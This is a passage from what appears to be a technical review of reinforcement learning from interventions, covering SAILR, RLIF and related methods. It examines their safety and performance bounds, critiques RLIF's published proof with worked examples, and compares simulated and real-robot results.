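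LaND also improved with further experience. Kahn and colleagues ran it on another 1.3 kilometres of unfamiliar sidewalk, added the new data to its training and tested it again on the same stretch. The average distance between disengagements rose from 101.2 to 218.3 metres, though some of the gain may come from having trained on that stretch.

### One takeover, two records

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) provides a guarantee that neither of these experiments had. It applies to SAILR, a system in which the learner's episode ends when an automated intervener takes over. The agent earns a task reward between 0 and 1 at each step, but an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and earns nothing more. The intervener has a *backup policy* that is very likely to remain safe from the starting state, even if it is useless at the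 task. For a small simulated vehicle, the backup policy is to brake.

Before each action, the intervener estimates the risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes its proposed action and the backup policy then takes control. It subtracts the risk of using the backup policy immediately. If the difference, called the *advantage*, exceeds a threshold η, the backup policy takes over. This comparison leaves the agent free to try something in states where even the backup policy is likely to fail. A limit on the absolute risk would be simpler, but in those states it could block every action without making anything safer.

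When a takeover ends the episode, the backup policy still steers the real system to safety, but in the learner's training data the proposed action leads to an absorbing state with a reward of −1. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train on these data because they resemble data from an ordinary task that can end in a penalty.

Wagener and colleagues prove two bounds for the learned policy when it runs alone, after the intervener has gone:

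performance loss ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε

risk of the learned policy ≤ risk of the backup policy + ε

The loss is relative to any chosen comparison policy, usually the best safe one. P is the chance that the intervener would override that comparison policy at some point, with later steps discounted by γ. The term ε is how far the learned policy falls short, because of imperfect training, of the best possible policy in the learner's altered version of the task.

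With γ = 0.99, a policy can earn at most 100. In the learner's version, a takeover therefore lowers the comparison policy's return by at most 101, the sum of the penalty of 1 and up to 100 in lost reward. If the probability of a takeover is P, the comparison policy's value in that version is at most 101P below its real value. The learned policy comes within ε of the best value in that version, and earns at least as much in reality, where no penalty applies. Its real value is therefore at most 101P + ε below the comparison policy's, which the published formula rounds up to 200P + ε. If P is 1%, that bound is 2 + ε, out of a possible 100. If P is 50%, it is 100 + ε and guarantees nothing. The performance guarantee is therefore lost if the intervener would often override good behaviour, however safe the overrides are.

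The second bound relies on the penalty for takeovers. Each takeover lowers the learned policy's return by at least 1 in the learner's version, so a policy within ε of the best triggers one with probability at most ε. In runs where it triggers none, it is no more dangerous than it was under supervision, when the backup policy could take over.

This simple form of the safety bound assumes that the intervener never underestimates the risk and that the threshold η is zero. Otherwise the bound grows by up to (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where σ measures how much the intervener underestimates the risk. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.08 adds 8, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. Wagener and colleagues used a threshold of 0.08 in one experiment and 0.2 in another, so the theorem doesn't explain the good safety records in those experiments.

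### Leaving the agent a way out

The safety argument depends on the set of forbidden state–action pairs being what Wagener and colleagues call *partial*, which means that every state with a forbidden action also has at least one permitted action.

If the set is partial, the best policy in the learner's version never triggers a takeover. Any policy that sometimes triggers one would do better if it replaced each forbidden action with a permitted one. Everything before the first replacement stays the same. From then on, the original policy would have received −1 followed by zeros, while the new policy receives 0 or more at every step. The same argument works for any negative penalty, however small.

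The argument holds only if step rewards are never negative. If each step gave a reward of −0.1, the permitted action could lead to a future worth −10, and the agent would do better to take the −1 takeover penalty and end the episode.

SAILR's own rule always permits at least one action in every state, because the least risky action cannot be riskier than the backup policy's choice. A human supervisor might not permit any. If a driver takes over only when a collision is already unavoidable, for example, every action in that state counts as forbidden. An external stop button raises the same problem, so Wagener and colleagues require that wherever the button might stop the agent, some other action must keep the agent running.

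Suppose an agent can earn 1 by moving to a second state, where the intervener overrides every action, or earn 0 by moving somewhere safe. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1, the first route is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Since this is more than 0, the agent takes that route, and without the intervener it goes straight into the unsafe state.

A penalty of 2 would fix this example but would be too small for a longer delay. If 100 steps separate the reward from the takeover, the penalty must exceed 2.7, and with 500 steps it must exceed 152. No fixed penalty works for every task, and very large penalties make the value estimates erratic.

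If the designer knows the longest possible delay, a formula in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a sufficient penalty. In this version, the agent receives −C at every step for ever once it reaches an unsafe state, and C must satisfy

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards, and H is the largest number of steps between an action that makes disaster inevitable and the disaster itself. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the doomed agent earns r_max until the end while the safe one earns r_min for ever. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C must exceed 0.106, which equals a single penalty of 10.6. With H = 100, the single penalty rises to 173. If every step pays −0.1, the formula gives 10 whatever the delay, in agreement with the earlier arithmetic.

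### Testing the penalty on a running robot

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks. In one, the small vehicle had to follow a circular path quickly while staying inside a region narrower than the circle. In the other, the half-cheetah, a standard simulated running robot, earned reward for its forward speed. One part of its body had to stay within a set range of heights, and leaving that range counted as a fall. In both tasks, SAILR led to far fewer safety violations during training than established methods for constrained reinforcement learning.

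Wagener and colleagues compared two interveners on the half-cheetah. The simple one predicted the robot's height one step ahead and stopped the episode if the height would leave a range slightly narrower than the safe one. The other used a planner that looked 16 steps ahead for a way to keep the robot upright. With the simple intervener, the robot never fell during training but was consistently unsafe once it ran alone. Wagener and colleagues think the forbidden set was not partial, because by the time a fall is one step away, the robot may have no action left that prevents it. With the planner, the robot remained safe on its own.

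Varying the penalty gave results that matched the trade-off in the paper's theory. For a penalty of size R, the learned policy's chance of triggering a takeover is at most ε/R, so a larger penalty tightens the safety bound. But it also increases how much reward the comparison policy could lose to a takeover, which loosens the performance bound. In the experiments, the robot learned to be safe sooner with larger penalties, and its final policy was safer but slower.

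When the planner intervened, any penalty above zero was enough for the robot to learn to be safe, as the theory predicts for a partial set, but with the one-step intervener the robot needed a relatively large penalty. So if a robot keeps triggering takeovers despite a modest penalty, it is worth checking whether the intervener is acting too late, before raising the penalty further.

These results do not show that a human's takeovers alone can teach a task. SAILR's agent also receives a task reward, and a program rather than a human decides when to intervene, using a model of the robot or a trained estimate of the risk. If the task reward were zero everywhere, every policy that avoided takeovers would have the highest possible return, and the performance bound would hold even for a robot that stood still.

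## How does RLIF learn from takeovers without a task reward?

SAILR's half-cheetah earned a reward for running, so takeovers only had to teach it to stay upright. An RLIF agent gets no reward for walking farther or finishing the task. Its only reward signal is a penalty when somebody takes over. Luo and colleagues presented the method at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024, with results from simulated robots and a real robot arm. Their agents often became far more skilled than the experts who corrected them. But the agents also started with recordings of the task, so it takes some work to separate the effect of the recordings from that of the penalty.

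### One round of training

In each round of RLIF, the agent trains on all the data collected so far and then acts for several episodes while an intervener watches and can take over. Each transition just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and all others get 0, including those where the intervener is in control.

The intervener's own actions receive a reward of 0, the highest available, but they can still lose value through their consequences. Suppose a clumsy correction leaves the robot in a position where it needs another takeover ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.99, training lowers the correction's value by about 90% of the new penalty.

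Luo and colleagues train RLIF with an unmodified version of RLPD, an existing off-policy method that combines earlier recordings with new experience. RLPD can make many training updates for each step of experience, and it keeps several value estimates instead of one. RLIF changes only the rewards in the data, so in principle another off-policy algorithm could replace RLPD.

Luo and colleagues first tested the idea on a six-by-six grid, where a computer can calculate values exactly instead of estimating them with a neural network. The agent had to follow a particular route from one corner to the opposite one. Only the intervener used the hidden rewards, which were between −0.1 and 0 on the route and between −1 and −0.1 elsewhere. After 20 rounds of five episodes each, the agent's values still differed from the true ones, but its moves along the route matched those of the best policy. The penalty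 for takeovers can therefore be enough for an agent to learn a good route, at least in a tiny world where the intervener objects to departures from it.

### The simulated intervener

The larger simulations ran for 100 rounds of five episodes each, far too many for a person to supervise across dozens of settings. Luo and colleagues therefore simulated the intervener, calling its steering policy π_exp and the value function of its reference policy Q_ref. In state s, where the agent's policy chooses π(s), the probability of a takeover is

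β if Q_ref(s, π_exp(s)) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

1 − β otherwise

The margin δ is how much better the intervener's own action must be than the agent's, and β is the intervener's reliability. At a typical β of 0.95, the intervener overlooks 5% of bad actions and takes over needlessly on 5% of the other steps.

A relative margin worked well in practice. The program multiplied the value of the intervener's action by a number such as 0.97 before comparing it with the value of the agent's action. For example, if the reference function assigns the intervener's action a value of 80, the agent's action needs a value of at least 77.6 to pass.

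The needless takeovers do limited harm because they affect good and bad policies alike. With γ = 0.99, and ignoring the steps the intervener controls, an agent that always acts well loses 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 to takeovers in the long run, while one that always acts badly loses 95.

### Learning from weak experts

Luo and colleagues used three standard simulated tasks. In "pen", a robotic hand with 24 joints turns a pen to a target position. In "walker" and "hopper", a two-legged and a one-legged robot must move forward. The researchers trained experts of different quality for each task and scored everything on a scale where 100 matches the performance of a strong reference policy. For pen, the score is the success rate.

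The table shows results with the weakest expert for each task. In the "random takeovers" column, the expert took over at random moments. Behavioural cloning has a single score per task because it does not use the expert's takeovers.

| Task | Expert's own level | RLIF | RLIF with random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| Walker | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |
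| Hopper | about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 65 |

RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger was smaller with strong experts on pen (88 against 73) and hopper (109 against 80). On walker, one version of HG-DAgger scored slightly higher than RLIF (113 against 109). In that version, a strong expert took over at random and held the controls 85% of the time. Copying the expert is reasonable when the expert is good and provides plenty of examples.

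Luo and colleagues also varied the quality of the intervener's judgement by training three reference value functions for walker on data from policies at levels of 10, 60 and 110. With the 20% expert steering, the agent's final score was 34 with the worst reference, 67 with the middle one and 103 with the best. Better steering made much less difference once the judgement was good. With the best reference, replacing the 20% expert with a 110% expert raised the score only from 103 to 109.

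The walker results in the table come from the best reference, so the "weak" expert there was weak only at steering. Its judgement of when to take over came from data at a level of 110. The DAgger methods lacked this advantage. Unless their takeovers were random, the expert took over when its action differed from the agent's by more than a threshold, and a weak expert's action is a poor standard. Part of RLIF's lead therefore comes from better information about when to take over.

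### How much did the penalty contribute?

Every simulated agent began with recordings from D4RL, a public collection of reinforcement learning data. Luo and colleagues put 50 expert episodes into the buffer for pen, 50 for hopper and 10 for walker, and set the reward for every step to 0. The DAgger methods trained on the same recordings before their first takeover.

In RLIF, 0 is the best possible reward. These recordings contain no penalties, so the agent learns from them that expert behaviour never leads to a takeover. Its own attempts do contain penalties, so it can raise its return by staying close to the recordings, even if it learns nothing from the takeovers about specific mistakes.

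The takeover rule also suggests that the recordings mattered. The intervener compares the agent's action with its own, not with the best one. An agent that copied the 20% walker expert exactly would therefore trigger only the 5% of needless takeovers, the same rate as a perfect walker. The penalty doesn't favour the perfect walker, yet RLIF's agents scored over 100. Something else must have favoured good walking, probably the expert recordings, although the agent's own exploration may have helped.

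The experiment with different reference functions does not settle this. A poor reference can prompt takeovers when the agent does something sensible, and so drive the agent away from the good behaviour in the recordings. With the worst reference, the score was 34, no better than the 44 for behavioural cloning. This shows that a bad reference does harm, but learning with a good one might still require the recordings.

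Random takeovers provide a rough test because their timing is unrelated to mistakes. Averaged over the three hopper experts, RLIF with random takeovers still scored 91, compared with 65 for behavioural cloning. It also scored higher on walker, 67 to 44, though its results there varied enormously between runs. On pen it scored lower, 35 to 54.

Random takeovers can help because the penalty falls only on the agent's actions. Luo and colleagues tried several rates of random takeover. At the highest, the agent acted for only one or two steps before the expert took over for 12 to 16. The agent's last action before each takeover got a reward of −1, so on average two thirds of its actions were penalised. Training then favours the expert's actions and those in the recordings.

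The timing of takeovers clearly mattered too. The strongest evidence is from the 20% walker expert. With the same recordings and the same expert, the agent scored 103 when takeovers followed the reference function and 19 when they were random. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the number of takeovers may also have differed. In the pen task, where Luo and colleagues plotted the takeover rate, well-timed takeovers became rarer as the agent improved, which gave it more time to practise alone, while random takeovers continued at the same rate. A cleaner test would keep the number of takeovers the same and shuffle only their timing.

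Behavioural cloning is a more informative baseline than HG-DAgger in these simulations. With the weakest experts, HG-DAgger scored below behavioural cloning on all three tasks, so adding the expert's poor corrections to good recordings apparently made the policy worse. RLIF's lead over HG-DAgger on walker, 103 to 12, therefore reflects the damage from copying a bad expert as well as the benefit of the penalty. With the weakest expert, RLIF beat behavioural cloning by 59 points on walker, 43 on hopper and 10 on pen. The pen scores varied by 14 to 18 points between runs, so it is unclear whether the takeovers helped on that task.

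Changing the rewards is simple, but the results also depended heavily on the learning algorithm. Luo and colleagues tried implicit Q-learning (IQL), originally designed for fixed recordings, with the same intervener. It averaged 43 on pen, 38 on walker and 27 on hopper, while RLIF with RLPD averaged 78, 104 and 109. On walker, IQL even did better with random takeovers than with well-timed ones.

### A peg and a piece of cloth

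Luo and colleagues then tested RLIF on a real robot arm with a human at the controls. In one task, the arm had to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. In the other, it had to hook a piece of cloth and pull it open. A person can see at a glance how well a cloth is unfolded, but it is hard to write a formula that measures this.

The policy chose the arm's actions from camera images, ten times a second, in episodes of at most five seconds. The operator took over by touching a 3D mouse and returned control by letting go. This time the buffer started with only five recordings made by a person, which were deliberately or unavoidably imperfect.

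After six rounds, or about 20 minutes including resets and computing time, the robot inserted the peg in all 20 test trials. After seven rounds, it unfolded the cloth in 19 of 20 trials. These results are impressive for so little training, but 20 trials leave some uncertainty, since a robot with a true success rate of 90% would succeed in all 20 about 12% of the time.

Five imperfect recordings are less likely to explain this success than 50 expert ones would be. But the operator's corrections also went into the buffer with a reward of 0, so the robot collected more examples of human control in every round.

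The operator's criterion for taking over was at least as important. The operator took over whenever the robot's behaviour looked suboptimal, even if it was safe, and would presumably have done so if the robot had hovered safely beside the hole. The penalty applied to slow progress as well as to mistakes, so the operator in effect supplied the missing task reward by choosing when to take over. A safety driver who reacts only to danger gives the agent much less to learn from.

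### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since compared RLIF with their own methods. Pronovost and colleagues reproduced its good performance in simulation when small mistakes prompted takeovers, but not when takeovers were sparse or late. Most of the other results are less favourable, for reasons that vary by study.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) compared RLIF with their own method, MILE, which learns from the corrections and from a model of when people take over. They tested on a simulated lander and three simulated robot-arm tasks. All methods started from the same mediocre policy, with no expert recordings. RLIF was unreliable and matched MILE only at inserting a peg.

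Korkmaz and Bıyık suspected that RLIF had too little data. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every method about as many takeovers as MILE had collected in at most 15 episodes, whereas Luo and colleagues trained their agents for 500. The simulated intervener also followed MILE's model of takeovers, which probably helped MILE. But the lack of demonstrations does not fully explain the result, because in a separate drawer-opening test, RLIF with five expert demonstrations still did worse than MILE with none.

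*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of learning without a task reward. People decided when to take over from a simulated robot, and a trained policy then supplied the corrective actions. On a cabinet-opening task, Zhang and colleagues compared the original form of RLIF with a version that had a reward of +10 for success and −1 for breaking a safety rule. The two performed similarly for the first 3,000 training steps, after which the original version's performance fell rapidly. Zhang and colleagues attribute this decline to the agent learning mainly to avoid takeovers, with nothing to direct it towards the goal.

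That fits the arithmetic of the takeover penalty, but it comes from one task, under harder conditions than in the original simulations. The agents had no demonstrations to start from. People could also take over at most five times in an episode of up to 50 steps, so any bad behaviour after the fifth takeover went unpenalised.

Adding a success reward did not make RLIF competitive on the harder tasks. The GAINS method succeeded in 94% of box-arranging trials, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 44% improvement over RLIF. GAINS estimates the range of returns that might follow an action, not just the average, and prefers actions whose bad outcomes are mild. RLIF also did poorly when a real robot had to plug in a USB connector. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the operator's poor view of the connector, which made takeovers late or inaccurate.

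To measure how inconsistent takeovers can be even with a clear view, they had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over ten frames, or a third of a second. For one operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. On the arm Luo and colleagues used, a third of a second is about three decisions, and the discounted penalty can easily reach back that far. But 3.3 seconds is two thirds of an episode, so a takeover that late could penalize actions that had little to do with the failure.

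The failure that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed with real people looks less damaging to RLIF because HIL-SERL, which does receive a task reward, also failed to learn within the same budget. The missing reward alone therefore doesn't explain the failure. The small budget alone doesn't explain it either, since 20 minutes at ten steps a second is at most 12,000 steps, and the real robot learned to insert the peg in that time. The length of the tasks may matter more. The peg episodes lasted no more than 50 steps, while the longer of the two tasks in the later study took about 400, which gives the agent many more chances to go wrong and makes it harder to trace a takeover to its cause.

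Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested the simulated intervener's rule against their recordings of human takeovers. A model that predicted a takeover whenever the robot's action was clearly inferior was right 11.4% of the time, slightly better than random guessing. It caught 45% of the real takeovers, compared with 61% for their model based on stalled progress. Ranking six learning methods by final success rate gave the same order with the stalled-progress model as with real people, but the inferior-action rule made HG-DAgger look better than it was with people. RLIF's simulated scores depend on a similar rule, so they may not predict how well it performs with a human supervisor.

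## What do RLIF's guarantees promise when the intervener is not an expert?

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how good RLIF's learned policy must be. It seems to answer the worry that a clumsy supervisor will train a clumsy robot. The bound uses the higher of two values, that of the expert policy that moves the controls and that of the reference policy the intervener uses to judge the agent.

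However, the published proof excludes the most interesting case, an intervener who judges well but drives badly. A simpler argument covers that intervener, but it requires a different takeover rule from the one used in the simulations.

### What the theorem states

Theorem 6.3 limits the *suboptimality gap*, which is the value of the best possible policy, V*, minus the value of the learned one. Both values use the true task reward, which the agent never sees:

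V* − V_learned ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

V_ref and V_exp are the values of the reference and expert policies, and δ is the intervener's margin. In the states that the learned policy visits, its action differs from the expert's at one rate and from the reference policy's at another, and ε is the larger of the two rates.

Suppose true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so no policy is worth more than 100. Suppose also that the best policy is worth 100, the reference policy 95 and the expert 20, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 1. The gap is then at most 5 + 5 = 10, so the learned policy is worth at least 90. On this reading, the theorem implies that a very poor driver who judges well when to intervene could train an excellent agent.

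The problems start with the assumptions, although two of them are ordinary simplifications. The intervener's reliability β must exceed 0.5, so that bad actions attract more takeovers than good ones, and training must produce a policy that exactly maximises the takeover reward. (For convenience, the proof adds 1 to every reward, so a step earns 0 with a takeover and 1 without one. This doesn't change which policy is best.) The analysis also leaves out the intervener's actions. It assumes that a takeover lowers the agent's reward but the agent carries on acting, whereas in the real algorithm the intervener may steer for several steps.

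The remaining assumption is that the reference policy and the expert policy both maximise the takeover reward. Luo and colleagues describe the second half of this as the expert's own policy not being intervened upon. This restricts how bad the expert can be, although it seems harmless because people rarely object to their own driving.

### Is RLIF at least as good as DAgger?

Corollary 6.4 gives a similar bound for DAgger:

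V* − V_DAgger ≤ V* − V_exp + δε/(1 − γ)

Here ε counts only disagreements with the expert. The bound no longer includes the reference policy, so it is weak whenever the expert is poor. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger under their assumptions.

That doesn't follow, because both formulas are upper limits. If one gap is at most 10 and another is at most 20, the actual gaps could still be 9 and 2. Luo and colleagues argue that their limits are tight, using an example with one state and two actions, in which a learned policy has exactly the gap that the formula allows. But this policy is only the worst of the maximisers. In the same example, always choosing the better action also maximises the takeover reward, and its gap is 0. (The calculation has a sign error as well. It gives the learned policy a probability of x₁ + δ of choosing the better action, where the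 result requires x₁ − δ.)

The corollary also isn't about DAgger. The policy in its proof again maximises the takeover reward, with the expert now serving as its own standard. DAgger has no takeover reward and learns instead to predict the expert's actions, which is why Li and Zhang, in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, can study such learning as classification. The two bounds therefore compare RLIF under a good judge with RLIF under an expert who judges by their own standard. This comparison is useful, but DAgger itself could do better or worse than either.

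Even the bounds aren't always in the claimed order, because the two formulas define ε differently. For example, the reference policy could be worth 95 and the expert 92, with the same δ of 0.05. If the learned policy copies the expert exactly and never matches the reference policy, ε is 0 in the DAgger formula and 1 in the RLIF formula. The DAgger bound is then 8 and the RLIF bound is 10.

### Checking the proof

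In the simulations, the intervener uses Q_ref to compare the agent's action with the one the expert would take. The theorem's assumption describes its rule as "similarly defined", but the proof in the appendix uses another one. There, a bad action is one that meets either of these conditions:

V_ref(s) > Q_ref(s, π(s)) + δ

V_exp(s) > Q_exp(s, π(s)) + δ

The first condition compares the agent's action with the one the reference policy would choose, rather than with the expert's action. Someone who drives badly could therefore, in principle, still hold the agent to a high standard.

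The next step in the proof is sound. Since β exceeds 0.5, a policy that maximises the takeover reward will avoid both conditions if it can. But the proof also takes the expert policy to be a maximiser, so the expert must avoid the first condition too. In every state it reaches, its action must lose at most δ in value, as measured under the reference policy, and an expert who drives badly doesn't meet that requirement.

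The proof then reaches inequality B.4, which puts the learned policy's value within δε/(1 − γ) of both the reference policy's value and the expert's. Those two values can therefore differ by at most 2δε/(1 − γ), which is 10 points with the numbers used above. In the promising example of the hopeless driver, the reference policy is worth 95 and the expert 20, a gap of 75 points, so the proof doesn't cover it. With a margin of this size, the proof also doesn't cover the simulated experts at 10% to 20% of full performance who worked with a much better reference.

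B.4 is also false in one direction. The takeover rule penalises actions that are worse than the reference policy's, but not better ones, so the learned policy can perform far better than the reference. The paper's two-action example shows this. Let the better action give a reward of 1 and the other 0, with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, and let the expert and the reference policy both choose at random, which has a value of 5. An agent that always picks the better action never meets either condition and has a value of 10. The difference is 5, but B.4 allows only 1. If B.4 were true, no RLIF agent could beat its expert by more than δε/(1 − γ), which would defeat the purpose of the method.

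This error can be fixed, because the theorem needs only the other direction, that the learned policy isn't much worse than the reference policy or the expert. This holds under the proof's rule, for a reason given below. But weak experts are still excluded, because the expert is also a maximiser and the same reasoning gives V_exp ≥ V_ref − δ/(1 − γ).

When ε = 1, the theorem guarantees the better of V_ref and V_exp, minus δ/(1 − γ), and under its assumptions this is never more than V_exp. For those assumptions to allow an expert with a value of 20 and a reference policy with a value of 95, δ must be at least 0.75, so the guaranteed value is at most 20. A smaller ε would help, but in tasks with continuous actions, such as the simulated walker, two policies will almost never choose exactly the same joint forces, so ε is close to 1 in practice.

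The assumption, theorem and corollary are the same in both the version Luo and colleagues posted in November 2023 and the later one, and no erratum is known.

### One state and three actions

A small example shows how much the guarantees depend on the standard of comparison. The agent always stays in a single state and has three actions, which give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 per step. With γ = 0.9, always choosing the first action gives a discounted return of 10, the second 6 and the third 2. The reference policy always chooses the first, so an action's reference value Q_ref is its immediate reward plus 0.9 × 10. The intervener knows these values perfectly but always chooses the third action when in control. The margin δ is 0.1.

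| Payment per step | Value if always chosen | Q_ref | Takeover if the standard is the intervener's own action (9.2) | Takeover if the standard is the best action (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | no | no |
| 0.6 | 6 | 9.6 | no | yes |
| 0.2 | 2 | 9.2 | no | yes |

An intervener who compares the agent's action with their own penalises nothing, because no action is worse than theirs. Every policy then earns the same takeover reward, including the one that always chooses 0.2 and is worth 2. An imperfect intervener's needless takeovers don't help distinguish the actions, since they occur equally often for all three. An intervener who drives just as badly but judges by the best action leaves only that action free of takeovers.

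Under the simulated rule, the first case is a counterexample to the theorem. Every policy maximises the takeover reward, so the reference and expert policies do too, as the theorem assumes. The agent may learn to choose 0.2 forever, which leaves a gap of 8, but the theorem's formula bounds the gap at min(0, 8) + 0.1 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Under the proof's rule, the expert's own action triggers takeovers, so the assumption fails and the theorem does not apply.

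If the intervener drives a little better and always chooses 0.6, the simulated rule penalises only the 0.2 action. The agent learns not to be clearly worse than the intervener, but takeovers don't teach it to prefer 1 to 0.6.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the driving

Suppose that the intervener takes over whenever the agent's action falls short of the reference policy's standard by more than δ, that is, whenever

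Q_ref(s, π(s)) < V_ref(s) − δ

Then every policy π that never triggers a takeover satisfies

V_π ≥ V_ref − δ/(1 − γ)

To see why, imagine that the agent acts for some number of steps and the reference policy then controls everything that follows. With no steps by the agent, the value is V_ref. With one step, it is Q_ref for the agent's action, which is at most δ lower, or there would have been a takeover. A second step by the agent costs at most another δ, discounted once, and a third at most δ discounted twice. If the agent keeps control for ever, the total loss is at most

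δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ)

The exact version of this argument is a standard result called the *performance-difference lemma*:

V_ref − V_π = the expected sum over t of γᵗ × [V_ref(s_t) − Q_ref(s_t, π(s_t))]

where s_t is the state that the agent reaches at step t under its own policy. Each bracket is at most δ, and it is 0 wherever the agent does what the reference policy would do. Counting only the states where they disagree gives δε/(1 − γ), which is the correct half of B.4.

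This guarantee does not depend on the expert policy, so it holds however badly the intervener drives. In the three-action example, it ensures that every policy that avoids takeovers is worth at least 9, and the only such policy is worth 10. If δ is 0.4, the action with reward 0.6 just avoids a takeover. Choosing it forever is worth 6, which is exactly 10 − 0.4/(1 − 0.9), so the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions.

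The guarantee still requires the intervener to catch every shortfall larger than δ in every state the agent visits, including uneventful ones. Needless takeovers don't invalidate the bound, but if they happen everywhere, no policy is free of takeovers, so the bound doesn't apply to any policy. The reference policy also has to be good. If it is worth only 3 out of 10, the agent may stop improving at 3 or slightly below.

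For the simulated rule, the same sum gives a weaker result. Let κ be the average amount by which the expert's action falls short of the reference policy's, as measured by Q_ref, in the states the agent visits. A takeover-free policy is then worth at least V_ref − (δ + κ)/(1 − γ). Worse driving by the intervener lowers this bound because the intervener compares the agent's actions with that driving. The guaranteed value is 1 with the 0.2 driver, for whom κ is 0.8, and 5 with the 0.6 driver, for whom κ is 0.4.

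Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, published a close relative of this guarantee. In their system, TS2C, a trained teacher policy takes over from a student when the student's action would lower the teacher's estimate of future reward by more than a threshold. They bound the return of the mixed policy, in which teacher and student share the controls:

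mixed return ≥ teacher's return − (1 − w) × threshold/(1 − γ)

where w is a takeover rate between 0 and 1. If the student never triggers a takeover, w is 0 and the mixed policy is simply the student, so the formula becomes the guarantee above with the teacher as the reference policy. TS2C isn't a method for learning from takeovers alone, though, because it uses the task reward to estimate the teacher's values.

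Xue and colleagues also analyse a teacher that takes over when the student acts too differently. This gives a two-sided limit, so the mixed policy can't be much worse or much better than the teacher. In their example, a student car wants to overtake a slow vehicle, but a cautious teacher prefers to stay behind it. A teacher that requires similar actions will block the overtaking every time, while one that compares expected returns will allow it if it is worthwhile. The two-sided limit is also looser, growing with 1/(1 − γ)² instead of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10,000 instead of 100 when γ = 0.99.

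Most later guarantees are still stated relative to the teacher's performance. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the mixed policy's return relative to the teacher's, and explicitly doesn't claim that the policy keeps improving. These bounds are enough to keep training under control, but they don't show that a student can outperform a mediocre teacher.

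Pronovost and colleagues come closer to the rule needed here. Their default simulated intervener stops the agent when its action is worse than the optimal policy's by more than a threshold B, so any policy that never triggers a takeover is within B/(1 − γ) of the best possible value. They point out that the theory of avoiding takeovers is much less developed than that of DAgger, and that existing methods implicitly rely on takeovers being informative enough to determine the desired behaviour.

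### When a small margin allows a large loss

If rewards are never negative, RLIF's guarantee rules nothing out in Luo and colleagues' simulations, even though their relative margin of 3% sounds strict. An agent can lose 3% of the value V at every step without a takeover, even if the expert performs as well as the reference policy. Because γ was 0.99, the guarantee allows a total loss of 0.03V/(1 − 0.99) = 3V, but a policy can lose at most V.

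Loose arithmetic is only part of the problem. Suppose that the only reward comes from reaching a goal and that the robot can wait without anything changing. Waiting one step delays the reward by one step, which multiplies its value by 0.99. That is above the 97% threshold, so there is no takeover. Every later wait passes too, because the reference value of an action is calculated as if the reference policy took charge immediately afterwards. The robot can therefore wait for ever and never earn anything, with no penalty apart from the needless takeovers that every policy suffers.

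To catch this robot, the intervener would need a relative margin below 1 − γ, which is 1% here. Real supervisors don't have to be so strict, because they can remember earlier steps. The people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues studied tended to take over when progress had stalled for several steps, which would catch a waiting robot even if each wait looked harmless. The proof doesn't cover such a supervisor, because it assumes that the decision to intervene depends only on the current state and action.

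People can also misjudge when to intervene. Xue, An and Yan argue in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that inaccurate monitoring can harm RLIF, and they have a separate "gating agent" request human control when it expects this to help. People then rate whether the request was well timed and whether their own latest stretch of driving was better than the one before. The learner still gets −1 for the action before each takeover, but it doesn't train on the human's driving.

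Their first theorem says that the mixed policy's value is at least that of the human or the learner, whichever is better, minus 2e/(1 − γ)², where e is the largest error in the reward inferred from people's preferences. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if e is below 0.005. A learned judge may well be more consistent than a tired operator, but the guarantee requires it to be extremely accurate.

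### How much data does it take?

Everything so far assumes that the agent finds a policy with the highest possible takeover reward. Luo and colleagues also estimate how many transitions this takes. They show that some algorithm can come within τ of the highest takeover return using a number of transitions that grows in proportion to

S × C/((1 − γ)³τ²)

apart from constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, and C, the *concentrability coefficient*, measures how well the data cover good behaviour. It is the largest ratio between how often an optimal policy visits a state and takes a certain action there, and how often that combination appears in the data. Halving τ requires four times as much data, and data that rarely contain the right actions make C large.

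Luo and colleagues note that this is no more than the number needed to learn from the true reward. The randomness of the takeovers requires further observations, but fewer. For a grid of 36 cells with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, their calculation requires about 1,450 observations per cell to average out the intervener's errors with 95% confidence. Their grid experiment used only 100 episodes, so the formula describes a worst case. It also applies to an algorithm that keeps a table of all states and lowers its value estimates for rarely tried actions. RLPD, the algorithm used in the experiments, works differently, and a robot with cameras has far too many possible states to list in a table.

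More importantly, the result concerns the takeover reward, and a policy can maximize that reward and still be bad at the task. In the three-action example with the 0.2 driver, every policy has the highest takeover return, so the agent needs no data to find an optimal one, and the policy it finds may have a task return of 2.

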